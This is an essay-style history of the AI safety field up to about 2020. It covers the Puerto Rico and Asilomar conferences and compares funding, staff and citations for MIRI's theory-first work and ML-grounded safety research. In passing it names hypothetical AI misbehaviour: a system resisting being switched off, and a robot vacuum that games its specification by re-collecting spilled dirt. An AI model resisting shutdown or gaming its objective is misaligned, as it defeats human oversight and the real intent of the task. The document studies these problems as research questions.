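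The moderator thought open discussion would help people coordinate, and believed many machine-learning researchers already held the same view, so hiding one post would change little. The post had also already spread to other sites, and it discussed safety, which the next post on the subject might not. Another commenter was uneasy about the attention given to Branwen's comparison of OpenAI with its rivals, because it amounted to a case for competing with OpenAI. Nine months later, the post's author called the post "shrill" because nobody had announced a project of that size.

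*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* likewise describes much "hand-wringing" in the AI safety community, since OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, about faster progress. It also gives a reason to worry less, which is that money spent on language models might otherwise have gone to more dangerous approaches, such as copying the design of the brain's cortex. These discussions show that by mid-2020 some forum members knew the argument for keeping quiet, and that a moderator heard it and published anyway, but they can't show that anyone had followed it in 2015 or 2019, when there was much less evidence that scaling worked and so less to reveal.

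Jessica Taylor's 2021 memoir about her time at MIRI comes closer. She recalled that people had discouraged her from writing a post about when AI would arrive because they thought serious public discussion would speed its arrival. In the comments, readers argued about whether endorsing scaling in public was harmful. Taylor was describing her own experience, but about four years after leaving MIRI, and the post she had in mind was about dates rather than scaling.

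No draft or message from before May 2020 has surfaced in which a forum writer held back an endorsement of scaling for fear of its effects. Some self-censorship about AI is well documented, but the evidence for it on scaling is mostly recollection, and more of the silence came from doubt that scaling would work. The people most confident in scaling were at OpenAI, and they had commercial reasons to keep their plans private, as well as any worries about safety.

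## The Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences

The Future of Life Institute, a charity launched at MIT in 2014, organized two private meetings that brought AI-risk theorists together with leaders of the AI industry. The first took place in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and the second at Asilomar, California, in January 2017.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the conference aimed to find research that would help people gain the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. The organizers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's talks or statements without permission. The scientific organizing committee included Legg, Hassabis, Suleyman, Stuart Russell, and the two chairs of the 2009 AAAI panel, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman.

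Much of the programme dealt with jobs and the law. On the Sunday morning, Hassabis and others discussed how and when people might create human-level AI, and the organizers asked them to leave machines' goals until the afternoon. Bostrom, Selman, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk then spoke about whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, and Legg and Yudkowsky joined the panel. A researcher could therefore join the morning session without sharing any of the theorists' beliefs. Most of the AI researchers there guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, according to Futurism's *What is AI?*.

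Sutskever, Christiano and Steinhardt appear in the group photograph with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Amodei, Hinton, LeCun and Bengio do not, so Sutskever and DeepMind's founders were probably the main representatives of deep learning.

### The open letter and its research priorities

The institute published an open letter on 11 January, as Galef (2015) announced in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had already signed, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The letter now has more than 11,000 signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Sutskever, Legg, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Soares among the prominent signatories.

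These people agreed on very little about the future of AI, but signing the letter did not require them to. Its main demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction".

The details were in a longer document that went with the letter, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They drew their questions from fields that had rarely worked together:

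| Question | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which jobs will machines take over, and in what order? | Economics |
| Who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone? | Law |
| Can autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war? | International law and human-rights campaigns |
| How can engineers prove that a program meets its specification? | Software verification |
| How can a machine infer what people want from what they do? | Academic AI, including a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Russell |
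| How can a system that rewrites itself trust the new version? | I. J. Good and MIRI |
| How can designers stop a system from resisting being switched off? | Omohundro, Bostrom and MIRI |

Russell and his co-authors used the same four headings (verification, validity, security and control) for present-day software and for far more capable machines. A verification proof has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". Even if the proof is correct, φ may be false in the real world, or ψ may be the wrong thing to ask for. For example, ψ might require a robot vacuum cleaner to pick up as much dirt as possible. If the robot keeps emptying its container onto the floor and picks up the same 20 grams fifty times, it scores 1,000 grams, and the proof that it maximizes dirt collected is still correct.

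The problems under these headings are harder for a machine that redesigns itself. Ideally, it would prove that its successor reasons reliably, but Gödel's theorem prevents a formal system from straightforwardly proving this about a system as powerful as itself. Russell and colleagues also wanted a theory of machines that do not fit the usual model of an agent, such as "powerful prediction systems", a phrase that describes GPT-3 well. But their main text mentions neural networks only once, in a passage on verification, and does not discuss what larger networks might do. Although Legg and Hassabis had helped to organize the conference, the long-term agenda drew much more on MIRI and Bostrom than on deep learning.

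"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" justified the long-term research by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even though a fire is unlikely. People could therefore sign the accompanying open letter whether they put the chance of human-level AI at 2% or 90%. The comparison supports a modest research budget, but it doesn't show how large that budget should be or whether anyone should build AI more slowly.

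### Musk's gift

On 15 January Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. In the announcement, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015), Musk said that leading AI researchers were saying safety was important, and "I agree with them".

Musk feared AI before the conference, and had tweeted the previous August that it was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In November he had dinner at Mark Zuckerberg's house, where LeCun and others from Facebook tried to persuade him he was wrong, as Metz (2018) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*. LeCun then signed the letter, and Musk said he agreed with its signers. The conference gave Musk a programme to fund, for which nearly 300 applicants sought grants and 37 projects received them. Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, helped it review the first round of applications.

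### Asilomar, January 2017

The second conference was held at Asilomar, where geneticists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of their work. Its confidentiality rule, which the organizers called a "FrieNDA", was looser in practice than the one in Puerto Rico. The organizers filmed the sessions and posted most of the talks with the speakers' approval, according to Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*. Conn's page has no video or slides from Legg's talk on superintelligence.

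Many more leaders of deep learning came to Asilomar than to Puerto Rico. LeCun, Bengio and Ng all spoke, and Sutskever attended. So did Amodei, who is missing from the Puerto Rico photograph. At a workshop before the main conference, he sat on a panel with Yudkowsky, Eric Drexler, Jan Leike and Percy Liang about what could go wrong with AGI. He later discussed the technical research agenda with Legg and Soares, MIRI's director.

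The main product was a list of 23 principles. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organizers wrote them:

1. They collected opinions from existing reports on AI and condensed them into a draft list.
2. They surveyed the participants before the meeting and revised the list heavily.
3. Small groups at Asilomar criticized the principles, added new ones and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one.
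4. A final survey measured support for every version, and the organizers kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

Any group larger than a tenth of the participants could block a principle, which favoured wording that people could accept for different reasons. One principle, for example, advises against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, took it as a reason to prepare for AI that is as capable as possible. Dan Weld of the University of Washington also agreed with it, but was bothered that it seemed to imply superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which he considered a distraction from unemployment and terrorism.

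The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) goes further than the 2015 letter. It mentions existential risks and superintelligence by name, and one principle requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI that improves itself rapidly, though it does not specify the measures or who would enforce them. The principle on racing is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but it includes no call to slow down. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who took part, said the group was trying to set standards for "a field that has no cohesive identity", according to Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*.

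### What the superintelligence panel agreed on

The best-known session was a panel of nine: Musk, Bostrom, Hassabis, Russell, Selman, Tallinn, Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and the writer Sam Harris. Asked whether superintelligence was possible, each said yes until Musk's turn, when he said "No" and got a laugh. The panelists also thought it would happen, though Bostrom said only "probably" and Harris made an exception for a catastrophe that stopped progress, according to Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*.

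They disagreed about how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI. Some expected it to take several years, while Musk thought it might take only days. Selman expected machines to pass people in some abilities well before others, which has turned out to describe language models well.

The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn’t kill us* (2017) took the panel's answer to mean that the only remaining debate was about when superintelligence would arrive. But the panel did not include LeCun, Ng or Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who all spoke in other sessions. Agreeing that superintelligence is possible also does not mean agreeing that it is dangerous.

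In remarks quoted by Big Think, Harris said people find it consoling that superintelligence may be 50 or 100 years away, but that this assumes they know how long it will take to make it safe. His argument also answers Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars.

### Whether the meetings changed anyone's mind

If the conferences persuaded sceptics, what those sceptics said should have changed soon afterwards. For the most prominent ones, it did not.

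| Person | Part in the conferences | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Signed the letter, spoke at Asilomar | 2014: tried to talk Musk out of his fears | 2019: machines would not want power unless people built that in |
| Ng | Spoke at Asilomar | 2015: compared the danger to overpopulation on Mars | 2023: accused companies of playing up the risk of extinction |
| Etzioni | Signed the letter, spoke at Asilomar | 2014: wrote that AI would empower people, not exterminate them | 2018: called worry about superintelligence "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists |
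| Bengio | Signed the letter, spoke at Asilomar | Thought Legg's forecast "pretty crazy" | 2017: worried mainly about people misusing AI; 2023: changed his mind about the timing |
| Selman | Helped to organize both | 2009: reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion | 2017: expected superintelligence, but unevenly |

Selman is the best candidate for a change of mind, but he could have changed it at any time over eight years, and in 2009 he was reporting a panel's opinion, not necessarily his own. Bengio and Hinton changed their minds six years after Asilomar, and ChatGPT is a far more likely cause than the conferences.

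It is equally hard to find a collaboration that began at either meeting. Christiano and Steinhardt both attended the Puerto Rico conference and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with others the following year, but Steinhardt had already argued alongside Amodei in the 2013 conversation with Yudkowsky. Christiano, Leike, Amodei and Legg were at Asilomar a few months before they published their paper on learning from human preferences. The meeting may have helped, though researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had other chances to talk. Grants are a more certain link between the meetings and joint work. In July 2015 the institute's programme gave £1 million to a joint project of Bostrom's institute and CSER, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

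### Respectability

The conferences arguably made it acceptable to work on the problem, even for people who were not afraid. In 2014 Russell said that researchers associated the subject with science fiction. In 2018 Allan Dafoe, an Oxford researcher who had spoken at Asilomar, told Metz that you could discuss AI's risks "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction".

AAAI's treatment of the subject also changed. Its 2009 panel had wanted to reassure the public, but in 2015 its magazine printed the open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with a note that nearly 7,000 people had signed it, including many AAAI Fellows. Later safety researchers also used the longer document. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) presents many of its proposals as ways to pursue the 2015 priorities.

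Other events in those years, including Bostrom's book and AlphaGo's victory, also made the subject more respectable, and nobody has separated their effects. The change was also narrower than Dafoe's remark suggests. Researchers could now study AI robustness without embarrassment, but Etzioni could still call fear of superintelligence a fringe position a year after attending a conference about it. Most respondents to the 2016 survey thought the problem could wait.

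### Competition between laboratories

Sceptics can point out that goodwill at the meetings did not prevent a race. DeepMind's founders helped to organize the Puerto Rico conference, and two of its guests, Musk and Sutskever, co-founded a rival laboratory, OpenAI, later that year. Amodei discussed safety with Legg at Asilomar, then led the training of GPT-3 partly to keep OpenAI ahead.

The principles might have made laboratories somewhat more careful, but there is little sign that they slowed anyone. California's legislature unanimously endorsed them in August 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Our history*, but this placed no duties on developers. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a letter in which researchers at AI laboratories said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Amodei and Legg are now discussing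 how to slow the release of the most advanced models, nine years after the conference asked developers to cooperate.

The institute that organized the conferences still describes itself on its home page as "best known for developing the Asilomar AI governance principles", and its page *Asilomar AI Principles* calls them "formative" for later work on AI ethics and governance. The principles allowed people to develop superintelligence as long as it served widely shared ideals and benefited all humanity. But in 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

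The institute has also changed whom it invites. It deliberately left the industry out of the coalition it brought together to write a new declaration on AI, published in March 2026. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told The Verge that corporate interests tended to dominate such events because of companies' size and money. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder who had helped to organize both earlier conferences, said the declaration was not an attempt to redo the Asilomar principles. Others still invite companies; in December 2026 King Charles III hosted technology leaders in Britain for the launch of another set of principles, on AI's existential risks, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

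## How much weight they had before 2020: money, staff and citations

Elon Musk's $10 million gift after the Puerto Rico conference was three times what the whole field of AI safety spent in 2015. In a field that small, a few donors and advisers could change what people worked on. We can get a fair idea of how much an approach influenced the field's agenda by combining its funding, its number of full-time researchers, how often other papers cited it, and whether newcomers heard that its problems were the ones to work on.

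### Sorting the research

Whether research counts here as ML-grounded or theory-first depends on how its problem is stated, not on whether it includes experiments. A theory-first problem would still make sense if machine learning had never been invented, while an ML-grounded one would not. Policy research and the verification of ordinary software count as neither.

Some cases are close to the line:

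- Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded in 2016, studies how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. That makes it ML-grounded, though many of its papers analyse small, idealized games.
- *Risks from Learned Optimization* is ML-grounded because it concerns trained networks, although it reports no experiments and MIRI supported it.
- MIRI's machine-learning agenda is ML-grounded too, but nobody can separate its cost from the rest of MIRI's budget. Counting all of MIRI's money as theory-first therefore somewhat overstates theory-first work in 2016 and 2017.
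- Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is philosophy and strategy, so it belongs to neither group, though its picture of AI is much closer to MIRI's.

### Spending from 2014 to 2017

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) added up the budgets of organizations that explicitly worked to reduce the risk from superintelligence. The total was $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, with a forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. The line-by-line estimates behind these totals give the following figures for technical research, in millions of dollars:

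| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Universities and independent researchers | 0 | 0 | 1.21 | 1.49 |
| MIRI's share | 100% | 70% | 40% | 37% |

MIRI's budget doubled over these years, but its share of the total fell by almost two thirds because other organizations grew from nothing. The company laboratories had nearly caught up with MIRI by 2016.

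The figures for companies are very rough, because AI Impacts estimated how much time each researcher spent on safety, partly from conversations, and assumed that a full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year. Several people had moved from MIRI and similar organizations to DeepMind and OpenAI. Someone who leaves a poorly paid job at a charity for OpenAI might cost ten times as much without doing ten times as much research, so company research grew more slowly than the spending suggests.

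### How the Future of Life Institute divided its 2015 grants

The institute awarded about $7 million of Musk's gift in its first round. The largest single grant, about $1.5 million, paid for the joint strategy centre at Oxford and Cambridge. Roughly $3.4 million went to 21 technical projects, based on estimates that assume each project spent 37% of its grant in 2016.

Judging by their titles, projects clearly about machine learning, such as Georgia Tech's "Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong", received about $0.8 million. Including projects on inferring human values and explaining AI decisions brings the total to about $1.6 million. Theory-first work received about $0.3 million, nearly all of it a $250,000 grant to MIRI. Most of the rest paid for verification and programming ethics into machines.

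MIRI received less than a tenth of the technical money, even though its ideas had featured heavily in the research priorities that came with the open letter. AI researchers chose the winners, and they mostly picked work that resembled their own. Researchers who feared catastrophe and backed neural networks did not get much either. Christiano received about $50,000 for a project on human oversight.

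### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that began as a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made AI risk a focus area in 2016 and soon became the field's largest donor. These were its main grants for technical research before 2020:

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Period | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI | $0.5 million | 1 year | Theory-first |
| 2016 | CHAI | about $5.6 million | 5 years | ML-grounded, borderline |
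| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | 3 years | General support |
| July 2017 | MILA, Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal | $2.4 million | 4 years | ML-grounded |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million | 3 years | Theory-first |
| 2019 | MIRI | $2.65 million | 2 years | Theory-first |

The amounts for MILA and for MIRI's later grants come from Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017), its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) and its page on the 2019 grant. The table omits a 2018 grant of $13.4 million to Bostrom's institute because that money covered strategy as well as technical work.

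The comparison depends almost entirely on how one treats OpenAI and CHAI:

| Grants counted | ML-grounded | Theory-first |
|---|---|---|
| All six | $38.0 million | $6.9 million |
| Without OpenAI | $8.0 million | $6.9 million |
| Without OpenAI and CHAI | $2.4 million | $6.9 million |

Open Philanthropy also made smaller grants to machine-learning researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, so the last two rows somewhat understate its support for ML-grounded work. Still, excluding OpenAI, the foundation funded both approaches on a similar scale.

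There is a good case for leaving OpenAI out. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected its grant to help mainly through a partnership with OpenAI, rather than through the work the money funded. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, was to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and the foundation proposed this much larger arrangement. The grant was worth $10 million a year, while OpenAI was spending an estimated $450,000 a year on safety research.

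The critic Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that OpenAI wanted the foundation's endorsement more than its money, since OpenAI's backers had reportedly pledged $1 billion. If so, the grant added little research of any kind, but it made OpenAI look like a safety organization to people who trusted Open Philanthropy.

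Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is better evidence of which organizations the foundation thought important. It wrote that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organizations that worked only on reducing risk. It acted on that judgement by giving OpenAI about eight times as much as it gave MIRI later that year.

### The advisers who reviewed MIRI

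Some researchers who backed neural networks and worried about risk influenced funding more directly, by advising donors. By August 2015 Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt were scientific advisers to the foundation. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) lists research they recommended, including better ways for algorithms to learn values that programmers would otherwise have to write by hand.

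The next year the foundation considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. MIRI chose five of its recent results for review. Christiano, Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, reviewed four of them, as did eight outside academics. A programme officer also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

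The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy said one way to sum up the discussion was that MIRI had produced about as much as a clever, unsupervised graduate student might in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. The foundation gave MIRI $500,000, a sixth of the larger sum.

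Two of the four reviewers therefore feared AI and expected neural networks to matter, and their judgement helped to cost MIRI $2.5 million. Christiano was the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work, so the two had not simply set out to defeat a rival. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have enough time to discuss the research with its staff.

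Open Philanthropy also had close personal ties to OpenAI before funding it. When it announced the grant, it disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers. It also disclosed that the two men shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties may have increased the two men's influence, so it is hard to tell how much of that influence came from their arguments.

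MIRI's setback lasted about a year. Its October 2017 grant was worth $1.25 million a year, nearly the amount that the foundation had turned down. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes the foundation's explanation that an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of "logical induction", MIRI's method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The method works like a market in which traders bet on the statements and no simple trading strategy can exploit the prices for long. Machine-learning researchers had also judged MIRI the first time, but this time one of them helped it.

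MIRI reported that 251 donors gave $589,248 in its 2016 fundraiser, more than Open Philanthropy gave it that year. The $5.8 million it raised in 2017 included gifts from people who had grown rich on cryptocurrency, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. In 2020 Open Philanthropy made its largest grant yet to MIRI, $7.7 million, so a lack of money does not explain why theory-first work lost ground.

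### Full-time researchers

At the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows and was still the largest technical safety group. AI Impacts estimated that DeepMind's safety team had the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers, most of them recently arrived, and that OpenAI and Google Brain each had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5. The higher estimate for OpenAI appears to count all of Christiano's time and half of Amodei's.

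Nobody made a comparable count for the other years, so most of these ranges are estimates from budgets:

| | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 4–7 | 5–8 | 10–19 |
| Company laboratories | 2–3 | 5–8 | at least 13 |
| Universities | a handful | 10–20 | 20 or more |

The 2015 and 2017 ranges for companies are estimated spending divided by $300,000 per researcher. The 2017 range for universities assumes $100,000 per researcher. MIRI's 2019 budget of $4.8 million would have paid for 19 researchers at its 2016 cost of $250,000 each, but MIRI was also hiring engineers. CHAI alone had a budget of about $3 million in 2019. OpenAI's paper on fine-tuning GPT-2 had eight authors, and the 2019 company figure adds them to the five researchers that DeepMind's 2017 budget would have paid for. That figure is probably well below the true number, though some of the eight did not work mainly on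 safety.

Although the estimates range widely, ML-grounded researchers probably outnumbered theory-first ones by 2017. The change came from several small groups, none clearly larger than MIRI. These researchers also had less influence than one would expect from their numbers, since DeepMind's safety team had trouble recruiting and little standing in the company.

### Citations

By the end of 2020, *Superintelligence* had thousands of citations. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences had hundreds each, and MIRI's *Logical Induction* had tens. The preferences paper's current total overstates its early influence, because researchers cited it far more often after ChatGPT made its method famous.

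*Concrete Problems* found readers quickly. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who reviewed safety research for donors every year counted about 95 papers that had taken up its problems by the end of 2017. But the reviewer doubted the value of many papers that made existing systems slightly safer, and thought such work probably sped up the arrival of unsafe AI.

Citations favour machine learning mainly because the field is so large. Suppose machine-learning researchers write 10,000 papers a year and theory-first safety researchers write 20, with 30 references in each paper. The machine-learning papers contain 300,000 references and the theory papers 600. Then a safety paper that attracts one in every thousand machine-learning references gets

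300,000 × 0.001 = 300 citations

while one that attracts a tenth of all theory references gets

600 × 0.1 = 60 citations

even though the theory paper matters far more to the people in its own field.

In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a December 2020 survey of research on the safety of transformative AI, Riedel and Deibel warn that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper. They found that papers on the edge of the subject, such as those on self-driving cars or interpreting neural networks, can dominate a ranking because they have wider audiences. They tried to limit this by leaving out papers whose authors would probably have written them without worrying about advanced AI.

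Citation counts also miss much of the work that mattered. MIRI kept most of its research private from late 2018, so other researchers could not cite it. Christiano published his case for preparing for prosaic AGI and *What failure looks like* as online essays, which researchers seldom cite in formal papers. Riedel and Deibel left such essays out of their statistics because their coverage was too patchy.

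Riedel and Deibel's count of papers better shows who was producing research. Organizations with a safety focus published 73 technical papers in 2019, and the largest contributors they name are CHAI, Bostrom's institute, DeepMind and OpenAI. MIRI is missing from that list partly because of its secrecy. Even so, a student looking for recent safety papers in 2019 would have found mostly papers grounded in machine learning.

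### What newcomers read

In 2015 newcomers to AI safety started with the work of Bostrom and MIRI. GiveWell recommended *Superintelligence* to readers who wanted to learn about the risks, though it did not endorse every argument in the book. In its guide for aspiring researchers, MIRI recommended textbooks on logic, set theory and probability. The Future of Life Institute's map of safety research has a long branch called "Foundations", with topics such as logical uncertainty and the "Löbian obstacle", a difficulty a machine faces in proving that its successor reasons correctly.

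In June 2016 *Concrete Problems* gave newcomers an alternative to MIRI's agenda, but in February 2017 AI Impacts still called MIRI's agenda the largest coherent research project in the field. AI Impacts wanted the community to help more senior AI researchers take up the problems in *Concrete Problems*, which suggests that too few had done so.

The yearly reviews for donors show a similar overlap. The reviewer called *Concrete Problems* arguably the best paper of 2016 and ranked it among the year's five most valuable pieces of work, along with three theory-first papers and a study of how to interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruption. The reviewer thought MIRI's turn towards machine learning might be a mistake, because ordinary researchers could do that work but nobody else would do MIRI's mathematics.

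In 2017 the reviewer's favourite paper was possibly the one on learning from human preferences, but the reviewer again chose MIRI as one of the main recipients of their donations, partly because OpenAI and CHAI already had enough money. The donations are therefore weak evidence of which research the reviewer thought best. In 2018 MIRI published almost nothing, and the reviewer admitted not knowing how to weigh work on existing systems against work on problems specific to superintelligence.

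Career advice changed more clearly. In 2018 the charity 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, published a guide for software engineers who wanted to work on AI safety. It advised them to practise by reproducing results from deep reinforcement learning papers, which was very different training from the logic textbooks MIRI had recommended.

By then Christiano's ideas had also spread among people who already worked on alignment. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo describes Christiano's writings as the main arguments that changed the community's outlook. Ngo recalls that alignment researchers discussed Christiano's amplification by far the most of the three leading proposals around 2018 for supervising systems smarter than people. Amplification is ML-grounded under the rule above, but Christiano defended it mostly by argument, so its popularity doesn't show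 that experiments had won researchers over.

The older arguments were still prominent at the end of the decade. The short version of Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* begins with the traditional argument that AI agents will optimize so hard that they produce extreme outcomes. Shah favoured papers with conceptual insights and barely covered areas he had not been following, such as interpretability. A reviewer who followed those areas would have given much more space to neural networks.

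ML-grounded work gained on theory-first work by all four measures, but at different times. Spending on it overtook MIRI's budget in 2016, if at least some of the university research counts as ML-grounded, and staff numbers did the same by about 2017. Advice to newcomers changed more slowly, between 2016 and 2018. *Concrete Problems* overtook MIRI's work in citations almost at once, but citations are the least reliable of the four measures, and Bostrom's book had far more than either.

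### The few who expected scale to be enough

Most of this ML-grounded work was not based on a belief that larger networks would be enough for AGI. Russell, whose centre received one of the largest grants, never held that belief. The academics who won the 2015 grants studied unreliable classifiers and ways to infer what people want, problems that would matter even if networks stopped improving. Christiano argued only that existing methods might lead to AGI.

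There were about 25 technical safety researchers in 2017. Amodei is the only one whose sympathy for the strong scaling hypothesis at that time is well documented, and he apparently spent about half his time on safety. Jan Leike, at DeepMind, argued for similar views in 2019. A few others may have agreed privately, but they would still have been a small minority.

Newcomers also heard little about scale. The reviewer for donors mentioned it in passing in 2016, noting that MIRI's plans might prove unworkable if building general AI only required adding enough layers to a neural network. Amodei made that case at length in a document he never released, so nobody could put it on a reading list.

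The $30 million for OpenAI was the only large grant to an organization whose leaders included believers in scale. In its published reasons, the foundation cited OpenAI's talent, shared values and likely importance if AI came soon, but not the prospect of building AGI by enlarging networks. The grant came more than a year before GPT-1, when OpenAI was best known for its work on games and robots.
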